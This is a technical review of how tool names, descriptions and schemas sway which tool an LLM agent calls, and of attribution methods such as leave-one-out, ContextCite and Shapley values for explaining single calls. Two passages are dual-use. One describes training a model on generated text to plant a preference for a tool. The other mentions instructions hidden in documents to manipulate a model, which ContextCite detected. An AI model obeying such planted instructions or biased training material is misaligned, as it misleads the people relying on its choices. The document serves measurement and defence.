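The interventions give much better evidence. Blankenstein and colleagues took Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, changed parts of the tools' text, and measured how far each change moved the distribution from the original one. They tried eight kinds of change, which included replacing names with random strings, shuffling names within a group, and replacing descriptions with random text. Three of the larger shifts for Gemini came from changes to descriptions:

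| Change | Average distance from the original shares | Standard deviation across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble every tool's description and parameter descriptions | 0.450 | 0.203 |
| Scramble only the favourite tool's description | 0.419 | 0.179 |
| Swap the descriptions of the most-chosen and least-chosen tools | 0.338 | 0.205 |

Scrambling the names as well produced the largest shift. Changing names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern but shifted less, by an average of 0.234 across the changes compared with Gemini's 0.310.

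Total variation distance can't be negative, so random noise always makes it greater than zero. If a model chose evenly among five tools and nothing changed, two independent sets of 500 runs would still differ by about 0.05 on average. The researchers report that the average distances varied across repeated experiments with a standard deviation of at most 0.084. The three shifts in the table are far too large to come from this kind of noise. Their order is less certain because each is an average over only ten groups, with a standard error of about 0.06.

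Commercial models can also change during an experiment. Blankenstein and colleagues at first saw unusually large variation in DeepSeek's choices and traced it to an update the company had made to the model between runs. They repeated all the DeepSeek runs on one version. If the update had come between the original and scrambled runs, its effect would have looked like an effect of the scrambling.

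The results of scrambling a tool's description are hard to interpret because scrambling both removes the information about what the tool does and makes the tool look broken. If only the favourite tool's description is replaced with random characters, a model could avoid that tool because it looks faulty, even if the original description had never attracted any calls. Scrambling all five descriptions makes every tool look equally broken, but then the model has to choose from a list unlike any that a developer would publish.

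A swap avoids most of this problem. Both descriptions remain fluent text that a provider wrote for a tool with the same function, so neither tool looks broken. If the description drives the choice, the calls should move with it to the other tool, as in the first edit in the invented example, whereas if the name or schema does, they should stay with the original tool.

The swap's effect on Gemini's choices varied between groups. In one group, it reversed the two tools' popularity. In another, the least popular tool gained only modestly, while the shares of tools that the researchers hadn't touched also changed. In a third, the swap made hardly any difference. The average of 0.338 covers all these outcomes, so it wouldn't help a developer predict how a new description will affect a particular tool.

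Gemini's choices moved substantially closer to an equal split after the swap. If descriptions alone decided the choice, the two tools would have exchanged shares, leaving the distribution exactly as uneven as before. It would also have stayed as uneven if descriptions had no effect. The change fits a mixed explanation, in which the favourite usually had both a better description and some other advantage, and the swap gave the better description to its weakest rival.

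### Why two studies rank parameters differently

Scrambling only the parameter text changed Gemini's choices least, but Li and colleagues found that parameter schemas had the largest and most consistent effects of the four fields they tested. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers edited different text.

Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameter descriptions but kept the parameter names. An argument named `city` is still easy to understand when its description is nonsense. Li and colleagues renamed and regrouped the arguments, for example by replacing `to` with `recipient_id`.

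Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameter descriptions of every tool in the group, so no tool gained an obvious advantage. Li and colleagues gave different schemas to tools in the same list, which lets the model prefer one to another. Blankenstein and colleagues made the more severe edit to tool descriptions, though, replacing them with random text, while Li and colleagues' edit was mild.

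So each study applied its harsher edit to the field that ranked highest. Neither ranking is a general fact about models, but the results suggest that parameter descriptions matter little when the parameter names are clear.

### Preferences without meaningful text

Scrambling all the tool descriptions made Gemini's choices less even. Its average distance from an equal split rose from about 0.37 to between 0.42 and 0.43 when descriptions and parameter descriptions were scrambled, with or without the names. If descriptions were the only reason for the uneven choices, scrambling them should have made the choices even.

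Most of this unevenness appeared only after the descriptions and parameter descriptions were scrambled. The scrambling moved the shares by 0.450 from the original ones, so nearly half the calls went to different tools. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes relies on cues that people wouldn't recognise as reasons. The scrambled prompts still contained parameter names and other parts of the schema, and Li and colleagues' results make these a plausible source of such cues. The random strings also differed from one another, and a model may prefer some of them.

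When a researcher restores the real description, some of the change in tool choice therefore comes from removing whatever preference the scrambled prompt had created. The researcher can't treat the scrambled prompt as a neutral baseline and attribute the whole change to the description.

### Exposure in training

Blankenstein and colleagues tested whether exposure in training can create a preference for a tool. They chose a language-identification tool from the provider API-Ninjas, one that Qwen3-8B almost never called, and had Gemini write about 3.5 million tokens of blog notes, how-to guides and similar documents that repeatedly mentioned it. They then trained Qwen3-8B on this text and ran the same requests again with the prompt unchanged.

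The tool's share of the calls rose from 0.006 to 0.122 after a third of the training text, and reached 0.128 by the end. In 500 runs, that is an increase from 3 calls to 64. The tool's description in the prompt did not change, so the extra calls came from the training.

Even after training, the tool received fewer than the 100 calls that an equal split would give it, so training didn't override whatever made the model choose it less often. The documents repeated the tool's name together with its description, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became more likely to choose the name or more responsive to the description. The researchers also don't report a control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, which would show how much the tools' shares of calls change after any extra training.

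This makes it harder to treat training and the description as competing explanations. Blanking a description can still correctly measure the description's effect in a model with a strong habit. But the measurement applies only to that version of the model, because further training can change the effect even if the description stays the same.

### Renaming a tool and keeping its description

In each BiasBusters group, all five tools fit every request, so no choice is wrong. Renaming experiments usually have one correct tool, so they can test whether an accurate description is enough for the model to find it.

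In an early experiment, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RoTBench*, from 105 requests. In one version they reversed some of the tool or parameter names or replaced them with random strings. In a harsher version they either shuffled all the tool names, so that each tool carried the name of another, or altered the parameters. GPT-4 picked the correct tool in 80.0% of cases with the original text, 84.3% with reversed or random names, and 60.0% in the harsher version. The rise from 80.0% to 84.3% is within the noise for a test of this size.

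GPT-4 could therefore choose tools from their descriptions when some names carried no information, but it did much worse when names pointed to the wrong tool. Shuffling the names probably lowered accuracy by more than the overall 20 points, because half the harsher cases changed only parameters, which Ye and colleagues found hardly affected which tool the models chose. If GPT-4 still got 80% of the parameter-only cases right, it got only about 40% right with shuffled names.

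In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, Qi, Tang and colleagues took about 1,000 requests from two public benchmarks and renamed only the correct tool for each. The new name shared no content words with the old one, and the description stayed accurate. For example, `currency_conversion.get_rate` became `fx_historical_lookup` but kept the description "Get the currency conversion rate from one currency to another at a specified date". In a separate version, they kept the name and reworded the description.

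| Version | Wrong tool, Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong tool, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| Correct tool renamed | 50.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct tool's description reworded | 31.6% | 29.4% |

These rates include calls to tools that aren't in the list. In the paper's opening illustration, a model keeps calling a tool by its old name after the researchers rename it.

The description stayed the same, so the name caused the rise in the second row. By the arithmetic of the weather example, at least 36% of Llama's correct calls depended on the original name. In the other correct calls, the description may have been enough without the familiar name, although the arguments and the lack of a better alternative could also have helped.

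The reworded descriptions still stated the tool's function, though sometimes in heavy jargon. For example, "Send an email to a recipient" became "Push a formatted notification via SMTP protocol to the target mailbox". The new names often gave little idea of what the tool did, as with `msg_dispatch` for the email tool. The table therefore doesn't show that names matter three times as much as descriptions. Comparing the two fields would require edits that remove about the same amount of information from each.

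Blankenstein and colleagues found smaller effects than Qi and colleagues when they scrambled tool names, but they usually changed the names of all five tools, and any choice was acceptable. Qi and colleagues made only the correct tool harder to recognise, and an obscure name does more harm when the wrong tools keep their clear names.

Qi and colleagues think the errors come from the models' existing habits. To look for such habits, they gave six models 300 requests without a tool list and sampled ten answers to each. On average, a model's most common tool name for a request appeared in 61% to 78% of the ten answers, depending on the model. The researchers then replaced the model's habitual tool in the list with an equivalent one that had a different name and a reworded description. Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly for 18.3% of the requests on which its habit was weakest and 79.0% of those on which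 it was strongest. When the list contained the habitual tool, the error rate stayed between 4.8% and 6.2% regardless of the habit's strength.

That last comparison makes it unlikely that the requests where the model had strong habits were simply harder, but the unfamiliar wording may still have caused some of the errors. Researchers could check this by giving tools names that are equally new but keep the expected meaning, such as `retrieve_weather_data` in place of `fetch_weather_info`. Qi and colleagues made such names, but used them to test a classifier that reads the model's internal state, and they report the classifier's results rather than error rates for the calls.

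### How training can reward ignoring the description

In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain how such habits can form. If the tools have the same names and order throughout training, a model that reads the descriptions and a model that memorises the names make the same calls and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour reading. High accuracy on the original tools doesn't show which of the two a model is doing, and researchers can only find out by changing the tools' text or order.

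Qi and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested three published methods that reduce tool-calling errors by training the model further on tools with standard names. Each method made Llama more accurate with the original names and less accurate with the new ones. With Gorilla, for example, Llama's rate of choosing the wrong tool fell from 22.8% to 13.2% with the original names but rose from 50.4% to 58.9% with the new ones.

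Some training methods try to force models to use tool descriptions. *Hammer* (2024) replaces the names of functions and parameters with random strings during training, so that only the descriptions explain what a tool does. Tajdini and colleagues replace names with neutral labels such as `function_01`, and also train the model to choose equivalent tools with equal probability when the labels and order change. In their tests, unfamiliar changes to the tools' text and order reduced a conventionally trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and their method recovered 10.5%. So two models with similar accuracy on familiar tools can depend on descriptions to very different degrees.

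### Tools planted with a known flaw

Another approach leaves the existing tools unchanged and adds flawed ones. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (August 2026), Anand and Chattaraj made altered copies of 12 working tools. Each copy, or "canary", has one of six flaws. They gave eight models 120 tasks, repeated each task with the tools in three different orders, and recorded which canaries the models called. In the main condition, each task came only with the types of canary assigned to it.

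The table shows the share of tasks on which a model called a canary of the given type at least once, when that type was in the list.

| Flaw in the planted tool | Average of six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description exaggerates the tool's powers | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Description omits that the tool needs authentication | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Tool handles only one special case | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
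| Description reveals that the data is old | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Tool carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Tool requires an argument the model can't supply | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

Anand and Chattaraj argue that when a model calls a canary, its choice was insensitive to the property they changed. For instance, a call to a tool with an exaggerated description would show that the model failed to question the exaggeration. That makes a wrong call more informative than in an ordinary benchmark, but the call alone often doesn't establish why the model made it.

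It lacks a baseline. An exact copy with no flaw would have received about half the calls, averaged over list orders. The rates in the table are all below 30%, though they can't be compared exactly with a half because some tasks need several calls and some lists contained several canaries. They still suggest that something about the canaries usually led the models not to call them.

The second type of canary needs authentication, but its description doesn't say so. A model could read the whole description, still make the call, and find out only when the call fails. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 tried to open a local text file with `private_read_file`. The name might have made it cautious, but it doesn't state the requirement.

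In another example, Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a five-day forecast for Mumbai and called `get_forecast_mumbai`, a canary that works only for that city. Anand and Chattaraj count this as a failure to match the tool to the scope of the task. But the user had asked only about Mumbai, so the tool's narrow scope looks like a good reason to choose it. The call is better evidence that the model noticed the specialisation than that it missed it.

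Many canaries change the tool's name as well as its description. When GPT-4.1 had to convert five miles to kilometres, it called `advanced_convert_units`, a tool described as having research-grade accuracy. The call alone doesn't show whether the model responded to the description, to the word "advanced" in the name, or to both.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to isolating the description. Anand and Chattaraj kept the canaries' names, schemas and tasks the same but toned down the wording of three types of canary. For example, "solves the hardest cases with research-grade accuracy" became "optimized variant with extended precision". GPT-4.1 had called these canaries on 57.9% of tasks with the exaggerated wording, and it called them on 49.2% with the milder wording. The difference of about nine points is a description effect as defined earlier, with the milder wording as the alternative.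 It is much smaller than 57.9%, so the exaggeration does not account for the whole rate.

This experiment tested whether the strongest models avoided canaries only because their wording made them recognizable. For the three models classed as frontier, an average of 7.9% of calls went to canaries with the original wording and 7.5% with the milder wording. Anand and Chattaraj take this as evidence that the models reason about the tools instead of spotting phrases. But they acknowledge that boastful wording can discourage calls as well as encourage them, so the milder text may have weakened two opposite effects that cancelled out.

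A model that first calls a canary may still go on to call a correct tool. Opus 4.8 did so in 82% of the few tasks where it had first called a canary, compared with 18% for Llama. Some of the first calls may have been tests of whether an unfamiliar tool worked.

Tajdini and colleagues' training method plants tools more cleanly by giving every tool a worse twin, described, for example, as deprecated or slower. Both tools have neutral labels and appear in random order. Many twins differ from the originals only in their descriptions, so if a model consistently prefers those originals across many labels and orders, the descriptions must be the cause. If it chooses each about equally often, it isn't using the warning. A single choice between the two would be ambiguous, because a model that ignored the warning would still pick the better tool half the time by chance.

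## Explaining a single call by removing parts of the prompt

The experiments described so far compare call rates over many requests. A developer reading a log usually has one prompt and one call, and wants to know which text in the prompt led to that call. The most direct method is to remove one part of the prompt and measure how much less probable the recorded call becomes.

### The leave-one-out score

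For any part s of the prompt:

leave-one-out score of s = log P(call | full prompt) − log P(call | prompt without s)

A positive score means s made the call more probable. A rival tool's description can have a negative score, because removing it may make the model more likely to call the tool it chose.

The researcher gives the model the edited prompt followed by the recorded call and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token of the call, so the model doesn't generate any new text. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that this takes one pass through the model for the full prompt and one more for each part removed. With 20 tools and three sentences in each description, scoring the descriptions takes 21 passes and scoring the sentences takes 61.

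In the earlier weather example, blanking the description lowered the call's probability from 0.80 to 0.72, which is a score of 0.11. A positive score also gives a lower bound, 1 − e^(−score), on the probability that the part was necessary for the call. The bound is 10% for a score of 0.11, the same as before, 50% for a score of 0.69, and 90% for a score of 2.3. If the model always takes its most probable token, the researcher also has to check whether removing the part changes the choice. When the call's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the score is 0.50, but the model still calls the same tool.

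A call contains a tool name and arguments, and removing a description can change how the model writes the arguments. If the model would now write "San Francisco, CA" instead of "San Francisco", the recorded call becomes less probable even though the model would still choose the same tool. To study tool choice, a researcher should score only the tokens of the tool's name.

Models that reason before calling a tool cause a bigger problem. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the birth date from the prompt may barely change the second sentence's probability. Similarly, once a model has written that it needs `get_current_weather`, the call is nearly certain with or without the description. The researcher has to let the model reason again from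 the edited prompt and see how often it still makes the call. The same problem is larger for agents that take several steps.

Irrelevant text can also get a substantial score in a single case. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, apply leave-one-out to tool outputs rather than tool descriptions. In one example, a model answers a question about a currency settlement with the outputs of 120 tools in its prompt. Removing the output that contained the price lowered the answer's average log-probability per token by 2.64, and removing the output of an irrelevant tool called TorqueIndex lowered it by 1.03. Over four requests of the same type, the average drops were 2.21 and 0.24. A researcher with only one call can't average out the noise, but can score some irrelevant sentences from the same prompt for comparison.

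### When the model hides its probabilities

Some commercial interfaces return no probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives Gemini and Claude as examples and estimates each probability from repeated samples. If none of 100 samples calls the tool, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is undefined, but the true probability is probably below 0.03. If the probability was 0.80 with the full prompt, the score, which is the drop in log probability, is then probably at least about 3.3.

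Counting changes in the majority answer needs fewer samples but is much cruder. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, identify which edits change a model's behaviour so that they can test whether the model predicts those changes. In one of their tasks, an edit counts as changing behaviour if the most common answer differs between samples from the original and edited prompts. Their worked examples use five samples per prompt. With that many samples in the weather example, the majority would change 18% of the time when the researcher blanks the description and 11% of the time when the researcher changes nothing, so the test could hardly detect the description's effect.

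*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated sampling by training a second model on prompts and responses collected from the original model. The second model learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, and can then score a new prompt without calling the original. The paper describes the result as observational attribution rather than causal modelling. A tool description that closely matches a call could therefore score highly even if the original model would have made the call without it.

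### Side effects of deletion

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Tool descriptions have the same problem. If a description reads "Searches for flights. It cannot book them.", deleting the first sentence makes it unclear what "It" refers to.

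Deleting part of a prompt also moves all the text after that part closer to the start. Position can affect the call rate by itself, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found when they moved a tool description into the system message. Deleting a sentence shifts the later text by only a few tokens, so the effect of the shift is probably much smaller, but it may not be zero.

Replacing the sentence with neutral text of the same length keeps the rest of the prompt in the same position, but the replacement may also affect the model's choice. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the removed words with mask tokens. That suits models trained to fill in masked words, but a chat model may never have seen a tool description full of masks.

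A practical check is to remove the part in two or three ways and compare the scores. Zhang and colleagues did this for tool outputs, either deleting only the output or also rerunning the later tools that had used it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91 and nearly always gave the same selection of tools, but the score of one sensor tool fell from 1.86 to 0.55 when the researchers left the later outputs in place. The ranking of the parts was much more stable than the sizes of their scores.

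### ContextCite

Leave-one-out tests each part with all the others present. ContextCite removes many parts at once, at random, and uses a regression to work out how much each one contributed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed it to trace a model's statements to sentences in documents, but it can score any text in a prompt. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d parts, usually sentences.
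2. Draw a random mask that keeps each part with probability one half, and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability p that the model assigns to its original response given the masked context.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from the masks, and use its weights as the scores.

The fitted model is

log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

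where vᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps part i and 0 if it deletes it. The transformation in step 5 is useful because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, while a linear model's predictions can take any value.

The researchers fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. This works well when only a few parts matter. If k of the d parts affect the response, the number of masks needed grows roughly with k log d, which saves a lot of computation. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the response, and 32 masks were enough, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 passes.

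Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the k parts with the highest scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the probabilities predicted from the scores for new random masks and the model's actual probabilities. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity.

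These tests favour methods that resemble them. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the drop after removing one part, because leave-one-out measures that drop for every part. The correlation test uses the same kind of random masks that ContextCite learns from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports a drop of 92 for AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out, and 45 for ContextCite on one dataset with Qwen3-8B. On the correlation test, ContextCite scores 0.87, slightly higher than AttriBoT's 0.85.

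Applying ContextCite to tool calls requires two changes. The masks must leave the tool names and schemas in place, because otherwise they sometimes delete the tool itself. They should also cover the user's request, because masking only the tool text would miss any cause in the request, which may be the main one, such as the answer-format clause in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's graph questions.

The weights also measure something slightly different from leave-one-out. Each weight is a part's average effect over prompts in which about half the other parts are missing, including, in a tool list, about half the competing descriptions. Li and colleagues found that a longer description helped a tool much less when competing tools also had longer descriptions, so a description's average effect over random masks may differ a lot from its effect in the real prompt.

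ContextCite is good at finding text that largely determines a response. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to manipulate the model, the method ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of the successful attacks. It could probably find an equally forceful instruction in a tool description. Assertive wording with just enough influence to decide between two good tools would be harder to find, and one of the method's few failures involved an instruction that changed the response only slightly.

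### Cheaper leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues kept the leave-one-out score and looked for cheaper ways to approximate it. AttriBoT combines four shortcuts.

**Caching.** Removing part of the prompt doesn't change the hidden states of the tokens before it, so the software can reuse those calculations. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it made the method about 1.6 times as fast. The saving is greatest for tools near the end of the list.

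The software first removes whole paragraphs to find which ones matter most, then scores only the sentences in those paragraphs. Tool lists already have this structure, with sentences grouped into descriptions. In the researchers' tests, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

A small model from the same family can score the large model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88.

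**Pruning.** The small model discards the parts with the lowest scores, and the large model scores the rest.

Together these shortcuts can be more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out. But Liu and colleagues measured the correlations on questions about documents, where models of any size tend to need the sentence that contains the answer. Models, even within a family, differ much more in how they choose between similar tools, so a researcher should check a small model's scores against some exact ones before relying on them.

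Discarding parts is also riskier in a tool list, because removing a tool's description changes the options the model is choosing between, whereas removing an irrelevant paragraph from a document rarely changes how much the other paragraphs matter. It would be safer to keep all the descriptions in the prompt and use the first round only to decide which ones to split into sentences.

Later methods are designed to use fewer model runs or to work with less access to the model. For example, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a method for commercial interfaces that return only the log-probabilities of tokens. A bandit algorithm chooses each new mask based on the results so far, instead of drawing all the masks in advance.

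### Text the model could do without

A low removal score may mean that the text is irrelevant or that the model already learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues tested the second possibility by training three models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions with six passages in the prompt, three from the training documents and three from documents the models weren't trained on.

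After the training, the three methods based on log-probabilities tended to give lower scores. The ranking of the passages also changed: the rankings before and after training scored only 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings. The researchers then used the scores to guess which passages came from the training documents, and did about as well as tossing a coin.

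Trinh and colleagues treat the lower scores as a fault, because a passage still supports the answer after the model has learned its content. For a causal question, though, a lower score is correct, since the model now depends less on the passage. The same applies to the description of a popular tool that appeared often in the training data, though a low score doesn't show why the model didn't need the description. Scoring the description again with the tool under a neutral name, like `tool_7` in the earlier example, would show whether the model had been relying on the familiar name instead.

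### Two sentences that repeat each other

Leave-one-out can also fail within a single description. Suppose a weather tool's description contains sentence A, "Gets the current weather for a city", and sentence B, "Use this when the user asks about conditions outside". In this invented example, the value v is the probability that the model calls the tool:

| Sentences in the description | Probability of the call, v |
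|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing either sentence alone from the full description doesn't change the probability that the model calls the tool, so leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero. But removing both lowers the probability by 0.7. A developer who deleted both sentences because of their zero scores would lose most of the tool's calls.

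Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by averaging a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. For part i out of n parts:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of parts other than i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

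Two sentences can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.7. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.35, and B gets the same. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the probability with all the parts and the probability with none, here 0.7.

However, no single edit produces a change of 0.35. Deleting A from the real prompt still has no effect, as leave-one-out correctly predicts. By dividing the credit between the parts, Shapley values help show that these sentences matter, but they don't predict what happens when a developer deletes one of them.

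They also can't distinguish repetition from teamwork. Suppose instead that the call has a probability of 0.9 with both sentences and 0.2 otherwise. Each sentence then contributes 0.7 when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, so both again get 0.35. Leave-one-out now gives each a fall of 0.7. A further quantity, the interaction, separates the two cases:

interaction = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

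The interaction between two sentences is −0.7 when they repeat each other and +0.7 when the model needs both. Zhang and colleagues use this interaction to bound the error from adding up leave-one-out scores. If a researcher removes r parts together and no two of them have an interaction larger than β in absolute value, the sum of their separate scores differs from the true change by at most β × r(r − 1)/2. In the repetition example, r is 2 and β is 0.7, so the bound is 0.7, which equals the actual error.

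ContextCite's linear fit has the same problem. Fitted to the four rows of the table without LASSO's penalty, it gives both sentences the same positive weight, but it predicts a probability of 0.38 with neither sentence, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both, when the true values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when several parts contain the same information. They suggest keeping a few masks out of the fit and checking how well it predicts the probabilities for those masks.

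Other methods look for interactions directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for a small number of strong interactions among up to about 1,000 parts, but it can take tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of parts interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern easily, so ProxySPEX fits a series of trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, it reproduced the models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than a linear fit, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. At the largest number of masks Butler and colleagues tried, a tool list with 60 sentences would take about 2,800 runs.

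### AgentSHAP

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's tools, treating each whole tool as one part. The value of a set of tools is how closely the agent's response with only those tools resembles its response with all of them. Horovicz measures this resemblance by converting both responses into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and taking their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning.

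The algorithm runs the agent with all the tools and records its response. It then runs the agent with each tool removed in turn, then with randomly chosen sets of tools, and estimates each tool's Shapley value from the results. Eight tools make 256 possible sets, and Horovicz's usual setting samples about half of them, which takes roughly 130 runs of the agent.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with executable tools. The eight included a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search.

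| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis three times on 9 prompts, with 3 tools | Average similarity of 0.945 between the sets of scores; expected tool ranked first every time |
| Remove the tool with the highest or the lowest score | Similarity to the original response falls by 0.67 or 0.05 |
| Add 4 irrelevant tools | Average score of 0.53 for the expected tool and 0.07 for the irrelevant ones; expected tool ranked first for 6 of 7 prompts |
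| Compare mathematics, finance and general-knowledge questions, with 6 tools | Expected tool has the highest average score in each area, from 0.45 to 0.57 |

The method clearly finds the relevant tool in easy cases, but two of the tests are weaker than they look. Three tools can form only eight possible sets, and the algorithm's usual setting runs up to six of them, so the results of repeated analyses are likely to be similar. The removal test measures how much similarity falls when the researcher removes one tool. The score is partly computed from that same quantity, so high-scoring tools are likely to do well on the test.

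AgentSHAP measures how much a tool's presence changed the final response. It removes the tool's name and schema along with its description, so it doesn't measure how the description itself affected selection. A tool that the model called because of a persuasive description could score near zero if the model would have given the same answer without the tool. A tool that led the agent to a wrong answer can score highly, because AgentSHAP compares responses with the original response rather than with a correct answer.

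### Measuring the description instead

Changing the removed part and the value function turns the same algorithm into a test of descriptions:

| Removed part | Value | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | Similarity of the final response | Whether access to the tool changed the answer |
| Tool's output | Log-probability of the final answer | Whether the output supported the answer |
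| Description only | Probability of calling the chosen tool | Whether the description affected the choice |
| One sentence of the description | Probability of calling the chosen tool | Which sentence affected the choice |

For the last two rows, every tool keeps its name, schema and original position in the list. Parameter descriptions stay too, unless the researcher wants to test them separately. The model doesn't need to run any tools, since the choice is complete once it writes the tool's name.

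*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) computes such a value from an open-weight model. It scores each listed tool by making the model start a call with that tool's name and averaging the log-probability over the name's tokens. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. Averaging keeps long names from scoring lower just because they are long, but it also means that the results aren't the model's real call probabilities. They also leave out the option of calling no tool, so they measure only which tool the model prefers if it has to call one.

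In another invented example, a model chooses between two weather tools with similar names and has called the first. The researcher blanks the descriptions in every combination and measures the probability of calling the first tool:

| Descriptions in the prompt | Probability of calling the first tool |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| First tool's only | 0.8 |
| Second tool's only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.6 |

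The first tool's description adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The second tool's description takes away 0.3 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its value is −0.25. The two values add up to 0.10, the difference between having both descriptions and having neither. These two large effects mostly cancel, so blanking all the descriptions together would make them appear to hardly matter.

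Scoring time rises quickly with the number of tools, even for leave-one-out, because each added tool requires another pass and makes every pass longer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, going from 15 tools to 120, eight times as many, increased the scoring time from 176 seconds to 8,158, about 46 times as long.

Shapley values require far more computation. Sampling half of all possible sets, as Horovicz does, would take over 500,000 runs for 20 descriptions. A researcher can instead draw a fixed number of random orders and add the descriptions one at a time in each order. Fifty orders of 20 descriptions take about 1,000 evaluations, which is manageable when each is a single pass. If the model's probabilities aren't available and each evaluation takes 100 samples, explaining one call this way takes about 100,000 samples.

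Researchers can save computation by first using leave-one-out to find the few descriptions that matter, then computing Shapley values only for those. Five descriptions, for example, have only 32 possible sets. But in the repetition example, the first step would discard both sentences, because each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Researchers can guard against this by also removing parts in groups, such as the whole description or all the sentences that mention the weather, before deciding what to leave out of the analysis.

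## Attributing a call within a multi-step run

An agent calls the model again after every tool result. Each new prompt contains the tool list, the request, all earlier calls and their results, and often the model's reasoning. A description that led the model to choose a tool at step one therefore also affects what the model reads at step five.

The history can also make a description redundant. Once the model has called `get_current_weather` and received a temperature, the history shows what the tool does. Blanking the description at step five may then have little effect on the model's tool choice, even if the choice at step one depended on it.

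### The next call and the whole run

A researcher can measure two effects of editing a tool description. The next-call effect is the change in the probability of one call when the researcher keeps the recorded history and edits the description only in the prompt for that call. The whole-run effect is the change when the agent restarts with the edited description and makes all its own choices.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to plan an afternoon in San Francisco. The weather tool's description includes the sentence "Check this before suggesting outdoor activities". The agent checks the weather first in 90% of runs with that sentence and 30% without it. It then books a boat tour in 80% of runs where the history contains a sunny forecast and 20% of runs where it doesn't. The booking depends only on the history, so the sentence's next-call effect on the booking is zero. But the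 agent books the tour in 74% of runs with the sentence (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 38% without it, so the whole-run effect is 36 percentage points.

Write P(x, H_y) for the probability of the call when the prompt shows description x and the history comes from runs with description y. The whole-run effect of replacing d′ with d then splits into two parts:

whole-run effect = [P(d, H_d) − P(d′, H_d)] + [P(d′, H_d) − P(d′, H_d′)]

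The first bracket is the next-call effect, averaged over histories produced with d. The second is the effect that comes through the history, which is the entire effect in the example.

The next-call effect can also be the larger of the two. An agent may skip a poorly described tool at step two but call it at step three, after another tool fails. The poor description then has a large effect on the call at step two but almost none on whether the agent ever uses the tool.

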